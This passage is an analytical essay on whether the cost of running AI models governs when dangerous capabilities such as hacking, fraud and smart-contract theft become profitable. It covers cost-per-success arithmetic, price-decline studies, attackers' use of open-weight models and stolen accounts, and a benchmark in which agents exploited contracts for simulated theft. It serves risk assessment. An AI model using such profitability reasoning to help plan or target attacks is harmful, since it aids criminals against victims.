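# Does the cost of running AI decide when dangerous capabilities cause harm?

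## How the cost of an attempt bears on whether an attack pays

Companies that build AI models, and some governments, test new models for dangerous capabilities, such as breaking into a computer network or carrying out a fraud. The result is usually a success rate, the share of attempts in which the model finished the task. A rate of one in a hundred could mean that the model largely lacks the ability, or that it has the ability but anyone who wants to use it must pay for about a hundred tries. In the second case, the danger depends partly on the price of an attempt, which can fall without anyone training a more capable model.

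A success rate alone isn't enough to tell which reading is right. *Beyond Success Rate* (Kassianik, Nelson and Singer, 2026) points out that tests of hacking ability commonly measure the best a model can do when the tester spends generously. Such tests don't show whether a criminal would find the same spending worthwhile.

### What one success costs

Inference means running a trained model to get output. Developers charge for it by the token, a unit of text that averages about three quarters of an English word. Prices vary widely between models. In early September 2026, *Models & Pricing*, the price list of the Chinese developer DeepSeek, showed $0.22 per million input tokens and $0.66 per million output tokens for the small V4 Flash model outside peak hours. *Claude Fable 5.2*, Anthropic's product page for one of the most capable models on public sale late that year, lists $8 per million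 input tokens and $40 per million output tokens.

Most long harmful tasks require an agent, a model that acts in many steps with tools such as a browser or a command line. An agent rereads its earlier work at every step. Developers store that text in a cache and charge much less for it, $0.20 per million tokens for Fable 5.2 and under a cent for V4 Flash off-peak. But agents reread so much text that cache charges often make up much of their cost, as DeepSeek (2026) noted when it replaced V4 Flash with a newer model. At these prices, an attempt with 100,000 tokens of new input, 2 million tokens of reread text and 50,000 tokens of output costs $3.20 on Fable 5.2 and about 7 cents on V4 Flash. V4 Flash may fail far more often, so its lower price per attempt does not by itself make it the better buy.

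To judge whether an attack pays, an attacker needs to know the expected cost per success. If each attempt costs *c* and succeeds with probability *p*, the expected number of attempts needed for one success, *n*, satisfies *n* = 1 + (1 − *p*)*n*, because the attacker always pays for one attempt and, with probability 1 − *p*, has to start again. So *n* = 1/*p*, and the expected cost per success is *c*/*p*. If each attempt costs $1 and one in a hundred works, a success costs $100 on average, which many attackers can easily afford. *Cost-of-Pass* (Erol, El and colleagues, 2025) used this ratio to compare models on ordinary benchmarks. It estimated *p* by running each model repeatedly, and *c* by multiplying the average number of tokens by the price and adding any extra charges. *When Success Rates Mislead*, by the security company Irregular, proposed the same measure for dangerous capabilities,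 estimated as the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes.

The $100 is only the average cost of a success, and an attacker may need to spend more. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) derives the chance of at least one success in *k* independent tries as 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. At *p* = 1%, an attacker who spends the whole $100 still has a 37% chance of failing every time, and needs about 300 tries to be 95% sure of a success. The estimate of *p* is also uncertain. One success in a hundred test runs is compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with true rates from about 0.03% to 5.4%, so the average cost could be anywhere from about $18 to $4,000.

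The figure also depends on the token budget, the most tokens a model may use on one attempt. According to UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, a low budget cuts off attempts that would have succeeded, while a high one adds the cost of tokens that achieve nothing.

A human could often do the same job. Erol and colleagues therefore compare the model's cost with an expert's fee and treat the lower of the two as the real cost of the task. If a competent and willing person would charge $80 for a task that costs $100 with a model, the cost ratio (the cost of using the model divided by the human's pay) is 1.25, and the model has not yet made the attack cheaper.

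### When the attack pays

Let *V* be the payoff from one success, and let *K* stand for other costs, meaning everything the attacker must pay for besides model use: infrastructure, labour, reaching targets, collecting and laundering money, the risk of arrest. The attack pays on average when

*V* > *c*/*p* + *K*.

This condition is an old one, with the cost of inference split out as a separate term. Cormac Herley of Microsoft Research, who studied the economics of cybercrime before today's language models existed, put it as the requirement that an attack's average gain exceed its cost. In *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale* (2014), Herley insists that the cost must include finding victims and turning access into money, and that the average gain must count failed attacks as well as successful ones.

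If *V* = $150, *K* = $60 and the success rate stays at 1%, the attack loses $10 on average when each attempt costs $1. If the price falls tenfold, to $0.10 per attempt, the attack makes an average profit of $80.

| Cost per attempt | Expected cost per success | Total cost | Profit | Model use as share of total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1.00 | $100.00 | $160.00 | −$10.00 | 63% |
| $0.10 | $10.00 | $70.00 | $80.00 | 14% |
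| $0.01 | $1.00 | $61.00 | $89.00 | 1.6% |

The attack breaks even at an expected cost per success of *V* − *K*, here $90. A 10% price cut would have been enough to reach that point. The next tenfold fall, from ten cents a try to one cent, adds only $9 to the profit, because by then nearly all the cost comes from other sources. In general, if model use makes up a share *s* of total cost, a tenfold fall in its price cuts total cost by 0.9 × *s*. If *s* is 5%, the saving is 4.5%, and even free inference would save only 5%.

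Whether an attack pays depends on price and capability only through the ratio *c*/*p*, the cost of an attempt divided by its chance of success. A model that succeeds ten times as often at the same price has the same effect on this ratio as one that costs a tenth as much and is no better. The distinction between price and capability is therefore less clear than "price rather than capability" suggests, except when *p* is zero and a lower price cannot make an attack succeed.

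*K* also combines two kinds of cost. Some, such as laundering the proceeds, arise once per success. Others recur with every attempt, so, like the cost of inference, they have to be divided by *p* to give the cost per success. If each attempt needs $1 of inference and 50 cents' worth of infrastructure, and 1 in 100 attempts succeeds, those two costs come to $150 per success. A tenfold fall in the price of inference reduces that to $60, not to $15, because each attempt still needs 50 cents' worth of infrastructure.

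Many attackers do not want money. For a state or someone acting out of ideology, *V* is whatever the result is worth to them, which may be far more than any criminal could earn from it. The condition still applies, but it restrains these attackers much less.

### Where the arithmetic breaks down

The expected cost of a success, *c*/*p*, is finite only if *p* is above zero. Erol and colleagues set it at infinity for a model that never succeeds, and no price cut changes that. But a test can't show that *p* is exactly zero. After a hundred failures in a row, the success rate could still be nearly 3%, so a success could cost as little as about $34 at $1 a try. Irregular asks evaluators to state how much they spent before giving up, because a task that stays unsolved after $10,000 in tokens is very different from one that the tester abandoned after $2.

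The attempts must also be independent, each with the same chance of success. Averages over many tasks can be badly misleading on this point. An average success rate of 1% over a hundred tasks could mean a 1% chance on each, at $100 per task, or certain success on one and no chance on the rest, in which case extra tries waste money. Schaeffer and colleagues found that models' success rates varied widely across 128 mathematics problems. On any one problem, the chance that every try fails shrinks exponentially with the number of tries, but the average over all problems improves much more slowly because a few problems have tiny success rates.

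Attackers may also learn from their failures. *COGNITION* (2025), a study of models that solve CAPTCHAs (the puzzles websites use to tell people from programs), applies its cost formula only to retries that do not adapt, and separately tests an attacker who reviews each failed answer before trying again. *The “Bubble” of Risk*, from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, reports that an adversary who uses computing power to refine an agent can improve the agent's hacking ability by more than 40%. For such an attacker, the *c*/*p* measured in a test without this refinement is too high.

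An attack costs more than its token bill wherever failure carries a penalty. At *p* = 1%, an attacker expects 99 failures before the first success. If each failure costs the attacker $5, say by getting an account or network address blocked, that adds $495 to a token bill of $100. A failed attempt may also alert the defender and close the path for good. If that happens after one failure in twenty, the attacker's chance of ever getting in is only about one in six, however cheap the tokens are. The Princeton researchers make a related point when they call for separate risk assessments for systems where the effects of earlier actions persist and systems where every retry starts afresh.

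### Many targets or one

How much a failed attempt hurts the attacker depends largely on the kind of attack. In a wide-net attack, the attacker tries many targets, accepts that most attempts will fail, and moves on from any target that resists. A single-target attack aims at one defended system. Irregular recommends measuring expected cost per success for wide-net attacks but warns against relying on it for single-target attacks, where a failure can lead the target to strengthen its defences or have legal and political consequences. For an attacker who can risk only ten tries, the success rate matters far more than the price. A model that succeeds 1% of the time gives that attacker about a 10% chance of succeeding at least once, while a model that succeeds half the time gives a 99.9% chance.

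Herley (2010), in *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale*, separates scalable attacks, whose cost barely rises with the number of targets, from non-scalable ones, which take effort for each target. One documented spam campaign sent 350 million emails and brought in about $2,800. At the minimum wage, that sum would cover an hour of work on each of 386 targets. In an experiment that Herley cites, 72% of people fell for tailored phishing emails (messages that trick the reader into giving up a password), against 16% for generic ones. That 4.5-fold gain doesn't make up for reaching so few people, since the spam campaign sent about 900,000 times as many emails. The targeted attacker therefore has to find unusually valuable victims, and there are few of them. According to the paper's abstract, fewer than 2% of Americans have above-average wealth.

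Dinei Florêncio and Herley argue in *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011) that an attack can work on some people and still not pay when tried on everyone. Knowing the name of someone's dog may occasionally open a bank account, but finding out the names of a million people's dogs costs far more than the answers are worth. This is a large part of how they explain why most internet users escape harm despite careless habits.

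This explanation may not hold for attacks that use language models, which replace the hour of labour with a batch of tokens. In *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025) argue that criminals have so far had to choose between attacking many victims in a generic way and tailoring attacks to a few, and that models will let them tailor attacks to many. In their simple model, the value of an attack is the profit per victim times the number of victims, minus the cost of finding a flaw and building a way to exploit it. A program with 10,000 users is cheaper to attack than one with 10 million, but not nearly a thousand times cheaper, so criminals leave it alone. Cheap automated search could make it worth attacking. Unreliable output is not a great obstacle, because the attacker loses only a tenth of the value if a tenth of the attempts fail.

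The attacker still pays for inference on each target, however, so doubling the number of targets doubles the tokens needed. In Herley's spam example, personalizing a message loses money if it adds more than about $0.00002 to the cost of sending it. At V4 Flash's off-peak price, that buys about 30 tokens of output, or 23 words. Spam is an extreme case, and an attacker who expects to earn even a dollar per target can afford a great deal of reading and writing. The attacker must still find the right targets. If one person in 10,000 is worth attacking and one attack in 20 has to succeed, Herley calculates that the attacker needs some visible trait that is 500 times as common among good targets as among everyone else.

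### Three rival answers

People who accept all of this can still disagree about which term in the condition holds attackers back.

One view is that price decides when dangerous capabilities cause harm. Irregular argues that once a model can carry out an attack on its own, even if it rarely succeeds, the cost of trying again is in some cases the only barrier left. Carlini and colleagues expect attacks that are too expensive today to become profitable as models get cheaper. If they are right, harm should rise after prices fall, even if models gain no new abilities, and it should rise first from attacks whose payoff is now slightly below their cost.

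Others would say that capability is the limit and that price soon stops mattering. An intrusion worth $50,000 is about as profitable at $1,000 per success as at $100. On this view, the important change is when a model goes from never succeeding to sometimes succeeding, which Irregular also treats as a real boundary. Falling prices then make the cost of repeated attempts trivial within a year or so. If so, harm should increase after more capable models are released, and price cuts should have little effect.

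The remaining answer is that other factors decide when capabilities cause harm, such as the skill to set up an agent, access controls, reaching victims and getting the money out. A criminal who can pay the list price of the best model may still be unable to get access to it. Anthropic diverts many cybersecurity requests to less capable models and reserves fuller abilities for security teams that it has vetted. Getting the money out is often harder still. Banks reverse fraudulent transfers, so thieves rely on money mules, who pass the money on in a form that no bank can recall. Each mule can be used for one or two transfers. Herley concludes that the supply of mules, not stolen passwords, limits the trade. Using a model to steal ten times as many passwords for the same money would therefore change little.

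This last answer is strongest if *K* stays constant, but *K* may change. In the Google DeepMind paper *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025) argue that the main danger is a collapse in the costs that have limited sophisticated attacks to a few attackers, such as the months of expert work it can take to find an unknown software flaw. They divide an attack into stages, from scouting the target to the final theft or damage, and look for the bottlenecks. A defender can learn little about what an attack would cost from a high score on an isolated hacking exercise, because much depends on whether attackers have been short of the skill it tests.

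## How fast the price of a given ability falls

An attack that loses money today may become profitable once the AI ability it relies on gets cheaper, and how soon that happens depends on how fast the price falls. Published estimates of the yearly fall range from less than twofold to 900-fold. They differ mostly because researchers priced different things, and only some of those differences matter to someone weighing up an attack.

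### Pricing a score instead of a token

Measuring how fast an improving product gets cheaper requires holding its quality constant. For AI models, researchers usually pick a score on a benchmark (a standard set of test questions) and find the cheapest model that reaches it at each date. That model's price is the price at fixed performance.

The price per token is a poor measure of what a given ability costs, because models differ greatly in how many tokens they use. Many recent ones are reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer. Suppose that in January the only model able to score 75% on some test costs $10 per million tokens and uses 2,000 tokens a question, or 2 cents. In June a reasoning model reaches the same score at half the token price but uses 20,000 tokens a question, or 10 cents. The price at fixed performance stays at 2 cents, since buyers can keep using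 the old model. In December a small model reaches the score at $1 per million tokens and uses 4,000 tokens a question, or 0.4 cents. Over the year, the token price has fallen tenfold, but the cost of reaching the score has fallen only fivefold. Token prices can also understate the fall, if a new model gets the same score with fewer tokens.

### The MIT estimate

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Progress*, avoided this problem by pricing whole benchmark runs. The MIT group collected the lowest token prices between April 2024 and November 2025 from archived web pages of Artificial Analysis, a company that tracks model prices. They multiplied these by the number of tokens each model had used when the research group Epoch AI tested it. The tests were GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions), a mock version of the AIME mathematics competition, and SWE-bench Verified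 (real software problems for the model to fix). They had 138 prices covering 93 models for GPQA Diamond, but only 21 prices covering 19 models for SWE-bench Verified.

For each benchmark they then fitted the equation

log(price) = β₀ + β₁ × logit(score) + β₂ × *t* + error,

where *t* is time in years and the logit of a score *s* is ln(*s*/(1 − *s*)). The logit stretches the scale near 0% and 100%. The coefficient β₂ gives the yearly change in the log of the price at an unchanged score. A value of −1.67, for instance, means that the price falls by a factor of e^1.67, or about 5.3, each year. The main results leave out any model that an earlier one had already beaten on both price and score, because a buyer who watches costs would ignore it.

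In this sample, the price fell 5.3-fold a year for the science questions, 11.7-fold for mathematics and 4.7-fold for software, which the paper rounds to between 5 and 10 times. Software is the closest of the three to hacking, but its estimate is the least certain. The 90% confidence interval runs from 0.7 to 32, so the data are compatible with a price that didn't fall at all. When the regression includes every model, even those that were poor value for money, the three rates drop to 3.8, 7.0 and 1.6.

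Gundlach and colleagues used open-weight models to estimate how much of the fall came from better methods. Developers of these models publish the parameters, so anyone with the hardware can run them. Competition between companies hosting the same model leaves little room for a markup, so its price should stay close to the cost of running it. Prices for open models fell about 4.6-fold a year on both science and mathematics. Improved chips make the same computing about 30% cheaper each year, which accounts for a factor of 1.4. Gundlach and colleagues attribute the rest, a little over threefold a year, to algorithms in a broad sense that includes better training data and model designs.

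That threefold figure covers only the models that offered the best value. Across all open models, the price of a given GPQA Diamond score fell only 1.2-fold a year, which is less than improvements in chips alone should have produced. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* accepts the threefold estimate but attributes most of it to distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the output of a larger one. If so, a cheap model with a given ability depends on someone having first built an expensive one.

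The rate also varies widely around the average. When Gundlach and colleagues grouped models by their GPQA Diamond scores, the price of reaching the top group fell 31-fold a year, while the price of reaching the bottom group fell only 1.7-fold.

### Why other estimates are so much higher or lower

In 2025 Epoch AI reported that the price of reaching a given benchmark score fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the benchmark and the score. Matching GPT-4 on PhD-level science questions got 40 times cheaper each year. These figures are for the price per token, so they don't account for newer models using more tokens. The top of the range comes from a trend line through only four models over seven months. In May 2024, matching the GPQA Diamond score of OpenAI's GPT-4o cost $7.50 per million tokens, and by December Microsoft's small Phi 4 did it for 12 cents, which gives a yearly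 rate of nearly 900 when the trend line is fitted. Epoch AI noted that the fastest falls were all recent and might not last.

A better figure comes from the same organisation's *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, September 2026), which tracked the lowest total cost per question of reaching given scores on five benchmarks over three years. This cost fell 13-fold a year on average, with falls of 7- to 10-fold for games such as chess and 16- to 19-fold for mathematics. In early 2025 an OpenAI model could score 75% on GPQA Diamond for about $0.30 a question. Just under 18 months later, another OpenAI model matched that score for $0.0004 a question, a 725-fold drop.

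The most useful finding for questions of misuse is that the price of a given level of performance falls fastest when that level is new. The rate is 75-fold a year at first and 4.7-fold a year two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that developers can briefly charge a premium for a new level of performance, until competitors and better technology catch up. This may also explain much of the gap between the top and bottom groups in the MIT data, since models had reached the top scores only recently. *What Happens When the Cost of Intelligence Drops 100x*, published by the software firm CatalystNeuro in August 2026, reports a thirtyfold fall in a single year, which fits the same pattern.

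Some of the highest figures are for the computing needed to train a model to a given ability, rather than to run it. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* estimates that this falls 60-fold a year on one reading of the data and 16-fold on another. Its forecast for the coming year is about 20-fold, with a range of 2 to 200. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites an older, much lower estimate that the training compute for a fixed level of performance halved every 8.4 months between 2012 and 2023, or fell 2.7-fold a year. Cheaper training lets more groups build a capable model with no safeguards, but it doesn't by itself make an existing model cheaper to run.

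Training and inference costs are linked because a developer can trade one for the other. Gundlach and colleagues use the rule of thumb that the number of parameters, and with it the computing per token, grows with the square root of training compute, so a model with 100 times the training compute costs about ten times as much per token to run. *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) found that for programs that play the board game Hex, ten times more training compute could replace about 15 times as much compute during play. Language models have no single exchange rate, but their developers can make the same trade. A company that expects heavy use can train a small model for longer, which adds a one-time cost but makes answers cheaper for every user, including those with bad intentions.

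*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) gives an estimate at the low end. It builds a price index of the kind statistical agencies use for computers, adjusting 21,024 list prices for a measure of capability drawn from 64 benchmarks. Between January 2025 and July 2026, the price per token at constant capability fell by about 40% a year, or 1.7-fold. The index averages over the whole market, while the other studies follow the cheapest model at each level of capability, which is the relevant one for a criminal. But Zhu also looked at the cheapest models above two fixed levels, and their price per token fell only 1.6-fold and 2.3-fold a year. If both this result and the 13-fold fall are right, much of the 13-fold fall must come from models needing fewer tokens for the same score, or from differences in the period and the benchmarks.

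Zhu could not establish any fall in the price per completed task. This is only weak evidence against the 13-fold estimate, because the token counts covered just 14 of the 87 models on Epoch's cost frontier. More seriously, six of the ten benchmarks anchoring the capability scale showed signs that test questions had leaked into training data. Leaving those six out cut the measured decline by more than half on two of Zhu's three methods. The same doubt applies to any study that holds a benchmark score fixed. A cheap model trained on the test questions can match an expensive one on the test but do worse at real work, so the price of reaching a given score can fall faster than the price of the ability it is meant to measure.

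### The newest models cost more to run

Running the best available model has become more expensive, even as the price of reaching a given score has fallen. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of setting a new record on their three benchmarks rose 3- to 18-fold a year. OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task running the high-effort version of its o3 model on ARC-AGI, a test of visual puzzles.

The price of matching an old score can fall while the price of setting a new record rises. If inference becomes ten times cheaper but the next small improvement needs a hundred times as much of it, the new record costs ten times as much as the previous one did. The price of matching the new record then starts to fall too.

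Progress depends more on higher spending in some subjects than in others. On GPQA Diamond, scores improved only about half as fast when the researchers held the cost of the run constant. In mathematics and software, record scores rose only 14% and 12% faster, respectively, than cost-adjusted ones. These comparisons involve only five to seven record-setting models per benchmark, so the exact percentages mean little. Still, they suggest that some new abilities are very expensive when they first appear, while others cost close to the usual amount.

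### From $50,000 to $100

Suppose a model can carry out some harmful task for $50,000 per success, and a would-be attacker breaks even at $100. If the price falls by a factor *r* each year, the wait in years is

*T* = ln(50,000/100) / ln(*r*).

The price has to fall 500-fold, which takes 3.9 years if it falls fivefold a year, 2.7 years at tenfold and 2.4 years at thirteenfold. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) uses a more cautious rate of fourfold a year, which counts only cheaper hardware and better algorithms, not competition between sellers. Even at that rate, computing work that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years.

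| Yearly fall | Where the rate comes from | Time from $50,000 to $5,000 | Time from $50,000 to $100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7-fold | Gundlach and colleagues, lowest scores | 4.3 years | 11.7 years |
| 4-fold | *From AGI to ASI*, hardware and algorithms | 1.7 years | 4.5 years |
| 5-fold | Gundlach and colleagues, low end | 1.4 years | 3.9 years |
| 10-fold | Gundlach and colleagues, high end | 1.0 year | 2.7 years |
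| 13-fold | Roodman and Bye, average | 0.9 years | 2.4 years |
| 31-fold | Gundlach and colleagues, highest scores | 0.7 years | 1.8 years |

The price of a new ability probably doesn't fall at a constant rate. If the fall starts at 75-fold a year and slows smoothly to 4.7-fold after two years, as Roodman and Bye found on average, the $50,000 task costs $5,000 after about seven months and $500 after roughly a year and a half. It reaches $100 after two to two and a half years, much as it would at a steady thirteenfold a year. Most of that time passes after the price has fallen below $5,000, so an attacker with $5,000 to spend has a much shorter wait than one with $100.

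Prices fall unevenly. In Zhu's index, half of the total decline happened in two of the eighteen months, and almost all of it came from new models going on sale rather than from price cuts to existing ones. An attack could therefore go from clearly unprofitable to profitable in the week someone releases a good small model.

Rising prices at the frontier, however, lengthen the wait for new abilities to become affordable. If each year's new abilities start out three times as expensive as the previous year's, and prices then fall tenfold a year, the wait grows by almost six months each year. If they start out 18 times as expensive, it grows by more than a year. The wait doesn't grow for abilities that depend little on heavier spending.

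### Does the delay give society time to prepare?

In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023), Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown distinguish two effects of cheaper computing. More people can reach a given level of ability (the access effect), and everyone can get more ability from the same budget (the performance effect). Because of the performance effect, the biggest spenders tend to be the first to find a dangerous ability. If they report it, governments get some warning before it spreads. The paper is about the cost of training, but the same reasoning applies to the cost of running a model.

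In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), Helen Toner calls the period between an ability's first appearance at the frontier and its wide availability the "adaptation buffer". Toner doubts that governments can keep dangerous abilities out of circulation for long, and proposes instead that society use this period to build up its defences.

The philosopher Toby Ord has pointed out that developers now buy part of their progress with longer reasoning instead of more training. According to the summary of his argument in gu-log's *AI Inference Costs Drop 5-10x Every Year* (2026), a company pays for training once and spreads the cost over all its users, whereas inference costs money with every use. This would be reassuring about misuse, because a dangerous ability that depends on long reasoning would cost every attacker a lot each time. Epoch AI replies that this cost doesn't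 last, because the price of a given level of performance drops so quickly. The figures above support Epoch's reply over two or three years, but Ord's point holds for the first months, which are the ones the buffer is about.

The buffer protects against only some attackers. A criminal group that expects $200,000 from an intrusion and has $50,000 of other costs breaks even at $150,000, so a price of $50,000 per success does not delay it. An attacker who breaks even at $5,000 has to wait seven months to a year for the price to fall far enough, and only those who need a price of $100 wait two years or more. A government agency that wants a particular secret may not care about the price at all.

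The people who gain time are therefore mostly potential victims of cheap, high-volume crime. Hospitals, banks and ministries attract well-funded attackers, so they would need their defences in place by the time the ability first appears. The performance effect makes this worse for them, because an attacker who could afford one success at $50,000 can afford about thirteen on the same budget a year later.

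The buffer also exists only for abilities that start out expensive, and the mathematics and software results suggest that some won't. The warning works only if testers spend enough to find the ability while it is still expensive.

Governments might try to lengthen the interval by restricting who can train powerful models, but such restrictions get harder to maintain as training requires less computing power. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates that the computing needed to reach a given ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year, and points out that any legal threshold set in units of training compute therefore has to keep dropping. If a single consumer graphics card were ever enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model, restricting access to computing power would probably stop working.

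### The price a criminal really pays

All of these studies use list prices and assume that the buyer is a legitimate customer. But developers of the strongest closed models can refuse an attacker's harmful requests, watch for suspicious use and close accounts. No one can do that once the attacker has a copy of an open-weight model.

Open models are also good value. In November 2025 Gundlach and colleagues found that they offered most of the best deals on GPQA Diamond at low and middle prices, while closed models had the top scores. Late in 2026 the best open models trail the best closed ones by some months. The strongest open models need far more memory than a home computer has, but Epoch AI reported in 2025 that the best ones that run on a consumer graphics card lagged the frontier by a year or less on several general measures of ability. Most of those measures involve short answers, and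 small models may lag further on tasks that take hundreds of steps.

Running a model at home doesn't save much money. A $2,000 card that lasted for three years of constant use would cost about 8 cents an hour, plus 6 cents for electricity if it drew 400 watts at 15 cents per kilowatt-hour. At 50 tokens a second, that comes to around 76 cents per million tokens. DeepSeek's off-peak price for output from its V4 Flash model was 66 cents. Handling several requests at once would lower the home cost, but the main benefit of owning the card, for a criminal, is privacy.

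An attacker who relies on open models must wait for one to gain the ability and for the price to fall far enough, and these delays overlap. Suppose a closed model first shows an ability at $50,000 per success, and open models catch up a year later. A well-funded group with a break-even cost of $150,000 could have paid from the first day, so only the year's lag holds it back, unless it can get past the closed model's controls. An attacker who needs a price of $5,000 is in nearly the same position, because a price falling thirteenfold a year reaches that level in eleven months. For an attacker who needs a price of $100, the open model arrives well before the price is low enough. Keeping the strongest models closed therefore delays rich attackers, on whom price has no effect, but does little to delay poor ones.

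Flat-rate subscriptions can also undercut the list price, because use within the provider's limit costs nothing beyond the monthly fee. If a $200 plan allows use that would cost $2,000 at list prices, a subscriber who uses all of it pays a tenth of the list price. Prices falling at the MIT group's upper rate would take a year to drop that far. The limits make subscriptions more useful for many small jobs than for one very large one, and the provider can still see what the subscriber is doing.

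An attacker using a stolen account doesn't pay for the tokens, so theft can bring the price of model use close to zero for a while. Whatever it costs to get the account belongs with the attacker's other costs, not in the price per token. Heavy use is likely to expose the theft because the owner sees the charges, and the provider can then cut off access. A $50,000 run would probably be noticed, though a few dollars' worth of messages may go unnoticed for a long time. Each attacker is also limited by how many working accounts they can find.

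Even honest customers may be paying less than it costs to serve them. Zhu warns that subsidies and strategic pricing may leave list prices far from costs. Falling prices could then partly reflect investors' willingness to absorb losses, and such prices can go back up.

### Chip shortages and the prices of 2026

The decline paused in 2026. Zhu's index shows no fall between January and July, and the average list price of the models on sale had risen by about 7% a year since January 2025. The prices business customers actually paid began to fall again in late summer. Fortune (2026) reported that between the start of August and early September, OpenAI's effective price fell by 38% and Anthropic's by 22%, though Anthropic still charged nearly twice as much. Only 3.6% of the businesses in its data, from the payments company Ramp, used open-source or Chinese models, but criminals have reasons to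 choose them.

A limited supply of chips is behind these movements. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* includes a November 2026 estimate that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, and a guide to AI chips that describes demand as still exceeding supply. This shortage caps total AI use, legal and illegal, but it does almost nothing to stop one attacker, whose $100 worth of tokens is a tiny share of the total. Mass campaigns would also have room to grow. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports an upper estimate of nearly 2 billion agents that could soon exist if they ran on cheap models.

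A shortage of computing matters more because it raises prices. Import AI, a newsletter on AI research, describes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's argument that computing could become ten or more times as expensive. He reasons that once models can do the work of highly paid people, buyers of that work will outbid everyone who uses the same chips for less valuable purposes. He expects the shortage to end eventually, when robots make chips cheaply.

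If the price of running a given ability falls tenfold a year, a tenfold price rise would undo one year of that fall. The rise would most affect spam and small-time fraud, which have thin margins, and would barely affect the theft of something worth millions. A criminal who already owns a graphics card and a copy of an open model would still pay for little besides electricity.

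## Theft from smart contracts

A smart contract is a program on a blockchain (a public ledger maintained by many computers) that holds money and pays it out according to its own code. People use smart contracts to trade, lend and borrow cryptocurrency without a bank, a practice known as decentralized finance, or DeFi. If the code has a flaw, whoever finds it may be able to withdraw other people's money. In November 2025, an attacker took more than $120 million from the trading application Balancer by exploiting an error in how it rounded numbers.

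Researchers can measure the economics of smart contract theft unusually well. The code is often public, an agent can carry out the whole theft by sending transactions, and the stolen currency has a market price. Researchers can also have an agent attack a private copy of the blockchain to measure what it would have earned, without harming anyone. Schneier (2025), in *AIs Exploiting Smart Contracts*, argues that a human process is itself a security feature. Smart contracts have no such process, so nobody checks a suspicious withdrawal before it goes through.

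### Simulated theft from 405 contracts

In December 2025 Xiao, Killian and colleagues published SCONE-bench, a test built from 405 contracts that real attackers had exploited between 2020 and 2025. They did the work in a research programme run by Anthropic and the training organisation MATS. An AI agent gets an hour per contract to find a flaw and write an exploit, a script that uses the flaw to take money. It succeeds if it ends up with at least 0.1 more of the blockchain's own coin than it started with. With eight tries per contract, ten models together exploited 207 of the 405 contracts, for $550 million in simulated theft.

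The training data of some models may have included accounts of these thefts. To rule that out, the researchers looked separately at 34 contracts that attackers had exploited after March 2025, when most of the models' training data ended. The three best models exploited 19 of them, worth up to $4.6 million. Claude Opus 4.5 had later training data, so its test covered only the 20 contracts attacked after the start of June. It exploited 13, for $3.7 million.

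A single contract supplied $3.5 million of that $3.7 million. GPT-5 exploited the same contract but took only $1.12 million, because it didn't drain every pool that had the same weakness. Across the 34 contracts, two flaws accounted for 92% of the total value. The size of a theft depended mainly on how much money the contract held when it was attacked, and more complicated code did not lead to larger thefts.

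These sums are not profits. The researchers chose contracts they knew were vulnerable, but a thief also has to pay to search all the sound ones.

### What a search costs

To measure the cost of searching, Xiao and colleagues ran GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 2,849 recent contracts with no known flaws. They started with 9.4 million contracts that had appeared on one blockchain over six months and kept only tokens that people still traded, with public source code and at least $1,000 available on exchanges. Running GPT-5 once on each of the 2,849 contracts cost $3,476, or $1.22 per contract. Both agents found two new flaws, worth $3,694 together.

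Here, *c* is $1.22 and *p* is 2 in 2,849, or 0.07%, so the expected cost per success is $1,738. The average payoff, *V*, was $1,847. That leaves $109 per flaw, or $218 for the whole scan, to cover every other cost. *p* depends on both how rare flaws are and how often the agent finds them.

The result depends heavily on the inputs. One of the flaws was worth about $2,500, but would have been worth nearly $19,000 in June, when there was more money to take.

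| Change to the scan | Model cost | Takings | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $3,476 | $3,694 | $218 |
| Prices a tenth as high | $348 | $3,694 | $3,346 |
| Only the $2,500 flaw pays out | $3,476 | $2,500 | −$976 |
| Only the $2,500 flaw pays out, at a tenth of the price | $348 | $2,500 | $2,152 |
| Twice as many flaws found, or each worth twice as much | $3,476 | $7,388 | $3,912 |
| The larger flaw found at its June peak | $3,476 | about $20,200 | about $16,700 |
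| Value filter removes half the targets but neither flaw | $1,738 | $3,694 | $1,956 |
| Value filter removes half the targets and the smaller flaw | $1,738 | $2,500 | $762 |

Doubling the success rate or the payoff adds more profit than cutting the price by a factor of ten, because a price cut can save at most the $3,476 bill, while takings have no such limit. Halving the price or doubling the success rate halves the cost per flaw, but doubling the success rate also finds twice as many flaws in the same contracts. Price matters most when takings are close to the cost of the scan. If only one flaw pays out, the scan loses money at 2025 prices but makes a good profit at a tenth of them.

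Lower prices also make smaller targets worth attacking, as Carlini and colleagues predicted. The last filter removed about 20,650 contracts with less than $1,000 available. Searching them would have cost about $25,200. At the same rate of discovery, the search would have found 14 or 15 flaws, worth at most around $14,500 in total if none yielded more than $1,000. At a tenth of the price, the search would be profitable if the average flaw yielded more than $174.

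Two discoveries are too few for a reliable estimate. The 95% confidence interval for the average cost per flaw runs from about $480 to $14,400. The average payoff is even harder to estimate, because it depends mostly on rare, very valuable flaws. If one such scan in a hundred found a $1 million flaw, the expected revenue per scan would rise by $10,000, nearly three times the cost of running the model.

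### Other costs, rivals and cashing out

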